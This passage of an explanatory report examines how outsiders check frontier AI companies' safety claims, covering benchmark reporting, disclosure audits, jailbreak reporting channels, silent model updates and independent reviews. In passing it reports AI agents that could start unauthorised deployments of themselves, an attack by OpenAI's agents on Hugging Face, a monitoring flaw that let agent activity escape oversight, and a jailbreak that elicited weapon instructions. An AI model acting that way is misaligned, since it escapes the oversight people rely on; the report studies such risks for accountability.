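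- Tests of the company's own checks. Anthropic plans to use red-teaming to test the methods with which it audits its models' behaviour.
- Open-ended searches for dangers nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues use the term this way, and most companies scored near zero on promises to do it.
- Expert assessments of a model's abilities, such as the ratings by biologists in Anthropic's system card.

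Readers can compare only activities of the same kind. If one company reports 500 hours of red-teaming and another reports 100, the first may have spent 450 of its hours testing office security. Even two attacks on safeguards can differ in the version tested and the time allowed.

### Evaluation Cards

Test scores have the same problems as danger levels, although they look easier to compare. *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, describes a system that collects public test results and puts them into one format. The researchers based the format on 52 papers about AI evaluation and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The format covers how a test is designed, prepared, run, maintained and published. Software fills in as much as it can from existing databases, so companies don't have to complete another form.

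The system records each score with its family of tests, any composite index, the individual benchmark, the part of that benchmark the model took and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on a benchmark called MATH-500. The system also matches different names that can refer to the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

The system then adds four signals to help readers interpret a score:

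| Signal | Question | How the system answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | It looks for basic settings, such as the limit on the length of an answer |
| Completeness | How well does the public record describe the benchmark? | It calculates the share of 28 fields that contain information |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | It separates developers' reports from those of outsiders, and lists known risks of the benchmark |
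| Comparability | Can the score be compared with others for the same model? | It flags differences of more than 5 per cent, and shows how the set-ups differed |

The 5 per cent rule is crude because it ignores chance. Suppose two teams each give a model their own random sample of 100 questions, and the model can answer half of all such questions. Their scores will differ by more than five points over 40 per cent of the time, even if both teams do everything right. With 10,000 questions each, a four-point difference would almost certainly be real, but the system wouldn't flag it. A flag is a reason to look at the set-ups, but it doesn't mean that somebody made a mistake.

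The researchers applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation the format specifies.

In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 per cent for the outsiders' records. Some of the gap may arise because the databases collect results with software, which can miss a setting that a company gives in a long PDF.

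For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was usually nothing to compare. How often reported scores differed by more than 5 per cent depends on which pairs are counted. Such differences appeared in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9 per cent) where several organisations had reported a score under the same rule, but in only 7.2 per cent of all pairs with reports from more than one party. The corpus consists of public benchmark results, so it is a poor guide to the private tests on which companies base many of their conclusions about weapons.

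### What a shared "partial" hides

An audit from November 2026 shows how companies can receive comparable marks for different disclosures. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. A person or another AI system can read this text to look for harmful plans, but that works only if the text is understandable and reflects how the model reached its answer. In this audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about whether their models meet these conditions. They used five indicators and marked each as fully reported, partially reported or not reported.

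All three companies got the same mark on every indicator.

| Indicator | What it asks | Mark for all three | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning and check the model's basic design? | Partial | Google says it may give access to raw reasoning; Anthropic says it would generally try to share highly relevant design details |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the text? | Partial | Google's measure follows the one the audit proposes; the others define readability differently |
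| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the model's actual reasoning? | Partial | Anthropic and OpenAI report tests of this with their models; Google has mostly covered it in separate research |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor? | Partial | Each company uses its own mix of scenarios |
| Uplift | How much does the reasoning help a monitor that can already see the model's actions? | Full | The tasks, conditions and measures differ |

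A company could get the same partial mark for testing only one subject, publishing the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or giving a summary instead of the raw data. A result in a research paper may be complete but hard to find, while a summary may leave out what a reader needs. A company that tests each new model for faithfulness also gets the same mark as one that has studied faithfulness separately.

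A "full" mark doesn't make the companies comparable. All three report uplift, but Davies and Bearman write that differences in method limit direct comparisons. A full mark also doesn't mean the findings are reassuring. OpenAI disclosed uplift for GPT-6 Astra and also reported that the model's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'.

The authors argue that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each of them. But they gave a full mark only for uplift, so nobody has yet shown that a company can fully disclose the other four.

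The choice of indicators also involved judgement. Davies scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them, and a co-author of the original version reviewed the scores. They consulted about ten other researchers, but nobody scored the candidates independently, and only scores 1 and 5 had definitions. The paper identifies the sources for the companies' marks and the typical reasons for a "partial", but doesn't describe a second scorer. Printing the reason next to each mark, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments, would have been more useful.

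### Should every company fill in the same form?

Standard questions would save readers from doing all this translation themselves. Companies' policies already share many topics that such questions could cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 policies it compared covered accountability and how the company would update the policy, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues applied the same 65 criteria to 12 differently organised frameworks.

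The main argument against a single form is that companies build different products, worry about different dangers and use methods that are still changing. Google, for example, has a danger level for models that manipulate people, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places persuasion outside the framework. A form based on OpenAI's categories would leave out some of Google's work. A form that prescribed particular tests could soon become outdated, and companies might train their models to do well on those tests. Researchers who commented on the original version of the monitoring audit advised against prescribing methods, and the audit's indicators mostly follow that advice.

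Because of that flexibility, three companies can answer the same question fully and still give answers that nobody can compare, as the results for uplift show. *Evaluation Cards* has a similar limitation. It uses a format that works even when most fields are empty, because people have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. The format makes gaps visible, but software can't supply information that companies never published.

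The objection is much stronger against standard tests and thresholds than against standard definitions. A company doesn't have to change its policy to explain it in common terms. A shared form could ask:

> For each danger level in your framework, who would be using the model, what could they do with its help, what tools would they have without it, and which of your models have reached that level?

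Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all answer this while keeping their own levels. The answers would immediately show the different users and baselines. OpenAI could say where else it covers manipulation, which would be more informative than leaving readers to notice the omission.

Even with shared definitions, test results would be comparable only if companies ran at least a few of the same tests under the same conditions, alongside any others they prefer. Someone would have to choose the common tests and replace them regularly. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate, and that countries should try to agree on standards of evidence. Companies would probably lobby for definitions that suit their own models, which is a reason to give someone else the final decision.

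## Testing company statements from the outside

Scores based on documents alone show what a company has published. People without inside access can learn a little more by asking the company what it has done, trying out a service it promised, or examining the product it sells.

### Asking for an account

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. That December the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked them what specific actions they had taken on each promise. It also asked those that had signed the White House commitments about their actions on them. Twelve of the 27 replied, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked for similar information in May and got some from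 85 per cent of the companies, so who is asking seems to affect whether companies answer.

The Brennan Center published the emails, so anyone can judge the answers. Amazon (2025), for example, wrote that it does "state-of-the-art red teaming" and "extensive in-house testing", which almost any developer could say. The table sorts some of the other statements.

| Company | What it wrote | Kind of statement |
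|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | It conducts "rigorous red teaming", both internally and with outside vendors | Generic |
| Inflection | It encrypts its model weights, and staff who handle them undergo additional background checks | Specific but unsupported |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT rejected an estimated 250,000 or more requests for images of five American politicians in the month before the 2024 election | Specific but unsupported |
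| TikTok | Of the videos it removed under one set of policies, it found over 97 per cent before anyone reported them | Specific but unsupported |
| Stability AI | Images made through its programming interface carry signed data that names the model and version | Specific, and a customer can check it |
| OpenAI | It publishes system cards with the results of adversarial testing | Evidenced, but in the system cards rather than the reply |

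Neither of the two large numbers shows how much the company missed. OpenAI did not say how many requests for such images got through, and TikTok's percentage covers only videos that it removed. If a platform had 1,000 forbidden videos, removed 97 that it found itself and another three after complaints, and missed the other 900, it could truthfully report 97 per cent.

Some of the most useful statements were unflattering. Eighteen months after promising outside testing, Inflection wrote that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts test its models and that it had no formal watermarking system yet. Stability AI disclosed that it set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it signed the White House commitments.

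Palantir attached a paper on how it tests AI tools. One example is a tool, still in development, that summarises patients' records for nurses at the end of a shift. Palantir described the checks and the types of error it would count, but gave no error rates. OpenAI and TikTok, by contrast, disclosed results but not the methods behind them.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the companies' answers on the election accord but "accepted their written claims as truthful and honest" without checking them. Google got two different ratings for the same promise, to educate the public, because it described its work in more detail in one document than in another. In one report it wrote only that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated the promise partly met. In its letter to Senator Mark Warner it listed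 information panels and a €25 million investment, and got the top rating.

Companies received the lowest rating only for promises they had not addressed. In about two-thirds of these cases the company had sent no report, and in the rest its report did not mention the promise. The lowest rating therefore shows only that a company did not answer, sometimes for innocent reasons (one signatory shut down two days before the deadline). A detailed answer does not prove that the company did what it wrote, but it puts a dated statement on record that a journalist, employee or court can later compare with the facts.

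### Reporting a flaw and waiting for a reply

Some promises are easier to test because they give outsiders something to use. In the White House commitments, companies promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour. Companies made similar promises to the British government.

In February 2024 one researcher looked up the reporting processes of 16 organisations and sent them test reports. The exercise covered both ordinary cybersecurity flaws and flaws in the models themselves, such as bias or ways around safeguards. It gave each organisation a score out of 20:

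| Score | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 16–18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Inflection |
| 12–14 | Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere |
| 4–9 | Salesforce, Adobe, Amazon, IBM, Palantir, Scale AI |
| 1 | Stability AI |

A company could have scored 17, enough for fifth place, just by publishing an email address and answering messages. Each company's press contact took only minutes to find, so the difficulty of running an inbox doesn't explain the low scores. Companies did much better on cybersecurity, where such channels have existed for decades, than on flaws in models.

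These scores also show how little a written statement reveals about whether a channel works. Palantir told the Brennan Center in January 2025 that since 2019 it had run a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. It had scored 5 out of 20 the year before. The statement and the score can both be true, because a bug bounty programme can be hard to use for reporting a flaw in an AI model.

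The 2024 scores are out of date. Stability AI, for instance, opened a page for reporting misuse the month after the exercise. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is a broader study of the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Where policies took a position, 90 per cent accepted reports about ways to copy a model, but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The researchers read the policies but did not send any reports.

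Even experts have trouble finding the right reporting channel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 specialists. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Someone reporting a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each. The FLARE-AI team has built a shared form to fix this, so it has an interest in showing that the present system works badly, but anyone can inspect the existing forms.

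The fullest recent account is Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. But anyone can report a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks to Anthropic without such an agreement, and may publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with the company.

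Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because they take long-term work to fix, and it relies on reporting buttons in its products instead. Google's perfect score in 2024 doesn't necessarily contradict this policy, because that year's exercise defined model flaws broadly, and a company could answer reports about many kinds of flaw while excluding jailbreaks.

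xAI directs people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests, and enclosed partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This is a single case, and both authors find jailbreaks themselves and want better treatment for people who do. But it was a serious report, sent to the address the company had given for that purpose.

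If a company doesn't answer a jailbreak report, its reporting channel did not work for the sender, but someone may still have read the message or fixed the flaw. A prompt reply is even weaker evidence about safety, because a company can thank the sender and do nothing. To learn more, the sender would have to try the same jailbreak again some weeks later, which can break the company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that legal protection for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

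### Is the model on sale the one that was tested?

Customers learn little from a published safety test if the model they use differs from the one the company tested. After release, a company can retrain a model, add a filter or change its hidden instructions without renaming the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the phrase in its title for changes that affect users and that the company doesn't disclose.

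They asked 29 questions about each of nine developers, using public documents and the ordinary API, the interface through which other software uses a model. The questions cover how a developer names its versions, whether it publishes a log of changes, how it retires old models, whether its safety reports identify the version tested, and whether outsiders can repeat results and monitor the service. OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta came last with 8. The answers about versions and safety tests matter more than the totals:

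| What an outsider can find | Developers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the exact version each general name now refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to confirm that the API serves the version in the safety report | 0 |

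OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which dated version produced them. Someone testing a dated version through the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", therefore cannot tell from the card whether it is the one OpenAI evaluated. ChatGPT users do not even know which dated version they are using, because none of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses this.

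Anthropic came closest by giving each recent model a fixed identifier and stating in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested the final released version. But for some dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to measure danger, but it means some of the scores don't describe the model on sale. Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that the identifier still refers to the same model, instructions and filters.

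One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore them. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, for the developers that record changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Its main result is still quite robust. On most checklists, a zero may mean that the company did the work but didn't disclose it. Here, a zero is correct even if the company keeps the link private, because the paper tests whether outsiders can make the connection.

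Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Replicate identifies every version by a hash, which a tester can record and use later to request the same version. These examples show that companies could disclose much more, though users still have to trust the host to run what it lists.

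### Detecting a change

Each reply from OpenAI's older API includes a code that is supposed to identify the set-up that produced the reply. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same request to six OpenAI model names. Even the most stable, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common of these appeared in only 19 per cent of its replies.

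This shows that a dated model name does not correspond to one fixed set-up. The model itself may not have changed, since the code may also change with the hardware or software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means. OpenAI's newer API does not return the code.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without such codes. At its lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins every answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers find up to five such prompts, record 50 answers to each, then ask again three times a day. If a prompt that used to produce two words starts to produce only one, the model has probably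 changed.

Researchers monitored 53 AI services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, where the company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. Most of the sampled models were inexpensive, so the result does not show how often the leading developers change theirs.

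The method compares a model's answers only with those from the first day of monitoring. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that this comparison does not establish which model was there at the start. An outside evaluator who tested a model before release could record its answers to such prompts and repeat them after launch. But evaluators often get an earlier version than the one that goes on sale, so the answers might differ for that reason. A company that knew the prompts could also tune the new version to answer them as the old one did.

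A stronger check needs the company's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which a model runs on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact model and settings that produced it. *Silent Updates* found no such system at any of the nine developers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a first test of a proprietary, leading-class model with cryptographic guarantees, in which neither the model's developer nor the people who wrote the questions had to reveal their secrets. The test required a great deal of coordination. This method could prove which model was tested, but customers would need the same proof for the model that answers them.

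Contracts are another obstacle to outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers' terms restrict it or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which ranked second for disclosure, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The other five have broader bans on using their services to build competing products. These bans may never affect an academic who tests for safety.

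A detected change shows that earlier test results may no longer apply. It doesn't show that the model has become less safe, since companies often change models to make them safer. If xAI had fixed the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported, its earlier safety tests would no longer have described the model exactly. Customers need a note saying what changed and whether the company repeated its tests. Even if no change appears, the model may differ from the tested one in ways that the chosen prompts don't reveal.

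### Claims no outsider can test

Some statements describe practices that have no effect outsiders can see. Inflection's chatbot would give the same answers whether or not the company ran background checks on the staff who handle its model weights. The same is true of programmes to catch disloyal employees, the security of test environments, and the rules for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company ran all the tests it describes, or whether it ran others and left them out.

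Outsiders can occasionally prove a company's statement false. For example, a hacker who reached its unreleased model weights over the internet would show that its security had failed. Even a thousand failed attempts, though, would not rule out copying by an employee.

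## Reviews by outsiders who saw unpublished evidence

A reviewer who sees a company's internal documents can check some claims that the public can't. But readers usually get only the reviewer's conclusions, and the company may have had a say in what the reviewer could publish.

In one well-documented example, a section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was "very low". The fear is that models able to do most research on their own could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could cause enormous harm if they had dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating AI research. The company understands this field best and treats it as an early sign of what models can do in others.

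METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May in two versions. The original covers Anthropic's text as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version assumes Anthropic would make certain corrections.

### Three separate judgements

METR picked out five claims that carried the argument and judged each in up to three ways:

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps that it could easily have filled?
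- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as the evidence allows?
- Agreement: does METR think the claim is well supported, by this evidence or any other?

For the first two, the possible ratings were "sufficient", "significant issues" and "critical issues". METR reserved "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and did not use it. These are the ratings in the updated version:

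| Anthropic's claim, in short | Information | Rigour | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate R&D in key fields, and isn't very close | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
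| It would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Not applicable | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, it will have to report more fully | Not applicable | Sufficient | Yes |

A single grade would have hidden most of this. A company can describe its evidence clearly and still conclude more than it supports, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The STREAM checklist grades only the reporting, so it could not have shown whether the argument was strong or the conclusion true.

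### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic could no longer tell from its automated tests whether Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. In one set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most. On another set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 limit for ruling out that level of ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

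The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR saw the survey questions and received summaries of what happened afterwards. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it at first, and Anthropic then contacted the five who gave other answers. It reported that those five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up below 50 per cent. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different".

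The biggest problem is that the lowest answer option covered too wide a range. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. A 40 per cent chance would hardly justify calling a risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

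Anthropic's public report gives the 50 per cent cut-off, so readers could notice this without inside access. Anthropic had also disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card. But only someone with unpublished material could have found the missing answer or seen how Anthropic worded the survey. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in" that level of danger. The table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable.

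The follow-up could have had the same effect. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, but if five people misunderstood the question in a way that made the model look more capable, others may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction. An employee may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. METR called this a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

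METR also treated the small sample as a minor issue. That seems right, since a survey of 160 people with the same answer options would have left the same gap. METR was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had given it reasons to distrust people's own estimates. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30 to 700 per cent.

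Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic did not explain why dangerous automation should appear in AI research before it appears in fields such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it. Second, METR objected that AI could be dangerous well before it replaced researchers completely. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could speed up greatly even if people still chose what to study. This is probably why METR was uncertain about the second claim in the table although it agreed with the third.

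### Why METR agreed anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but would not have been enough.

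Part of this evidence, from months of public use, did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion. It can show afterwards that the release was safe, but it can't have justified the decision to release. Such evidence is also unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody outside could report what it did. So although METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, its review gives little reason to trust a similar argument about the next model.

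By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. METR took about seven weeks from the official start on 6 March to deliver its final text. According to an article on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low" in its August Risk Report and wrote that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

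METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the February report. For the first, METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up. The second was to add the word "modest" to Anthropic's summary, because the survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model. Omitting the word made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

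In its original review, METR found a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the updated version it found none, because it assumed that Anthropic would fix the problem. Quoting only the updated version could give the impression that the survey summary had been accurate all along. METR recommends that readers use the original.

### Was METR free to criticise?

METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could then say that Anthropic had removed some. METR reported that "No redactions happened."

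Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to limit companies to redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This weakened the veto, because people could have asked why a review never appeared.

Anthropic did not block a review that called its evidence inadequate, which counts in favour of both organisations. But readers see only the reviews that nobody vetoed, and a reviewer who knows about a veto may choose milder words even if it is never used. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and a draft in April. Such exchanges help remove mistakes, and this one seems to have led to the planned corrections, but outsiders can't see what else changed between the drafts.

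Readers can tell from the absence of redactions that Anthropic removed nothing from METR's text, but not whether Anthropic showed METR everything relevant. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) again received a report that included the passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, five in all. In the May review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal tests and survey answers out of the public report.

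Outside review also depends on someone requesting it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August report, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

### A report that companies could not veto

Later in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small deployments of themselves without permission, but could not have made these very hard to stop.

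METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their unpublished information could appear in the public report. They had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence, as METR acknowledged. Any of them could have left without notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR had itself admitted that its need for good relationships affected its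 choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Despite these limits, this kind of study can support firmer conclusions than a review of one company's argument. METR didn't have to start from what a company had chosen to claim, and could run its own tests on models the public had never seen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access allowed a conclusion without the caveats of earlier projects. It also argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model on release. The report is an update for METR's supporters, so it presents the work favorably, but the second argument is sound because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

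The table compares these terms with those of two later engagements, described below.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's section on automated R&D, published May 2026 | Internal documents, the survey questions and written answers | Veto the review or redact sensitive information |
| Frontier Risk Report, published May 2026 | The best internal models of four companies, with raw reasoning, and unpublished information | Withdraw silently, or remove its own unpublished information |
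| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, July and August 2026 | Transcripts and staff, but not the model involved | Redact anything unpublished except an agreed description of the engagement |
| METR team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but not veto publication |

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could describe any row of that table. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence an audit can justify.

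| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangers that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of models, plus incident records and interviews across the company | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
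| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, decisions and records of computer use | Most concealment; major training runs that the company hid | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

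The levels measure how much a reader can rely on the audit, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

An audit's assurance level also affects what the auditor can honestly write. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests through the ordinary programming interface found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for this release. Either statement can go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish the assumptions behind a conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when those assumptions no longer hold.

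By these definitions, METR's review of the February report was probably closest to AAL-1, although it lasted nearly two months. METR found a miscounted answer by comparing Anthropic's summary with material that Anthropic supplied. It would have had little chance of detecting made-up answers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment in the necessary technology. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They think someone other than the audited company should pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

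They also propose that an auditor assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. Unlike a reader who notices that a company's report omits something, an auditor knows what it asked for and whether the company had it.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work in a developer's offices, with access similar to that of the developer's own risk-assessment staff. They could test live systems, read internal records, attend meetings and question employees. If accounts conflicted, they could follow up immediately.

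The paper draws on two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents. They found that changing one setting mislabelled an agent's activity, so much of it could escape monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of learning about it. A document review might have missed both problems because a company can't document flaws it doesn't know about.

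The second trial followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after asking for more transcripts and an explanation of how OpenAI had selected the data. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

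The researchers recommend that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give a reason. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. Other industries have precedents, such as US nuclear power, where every plant has at least two government inspectors based on site.

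Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

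OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Like "external testing", "embedded" can evidently mean many different things, so a company that uses the word should also publish the terms of the arrangement.

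### Cost, confidentiality and capture

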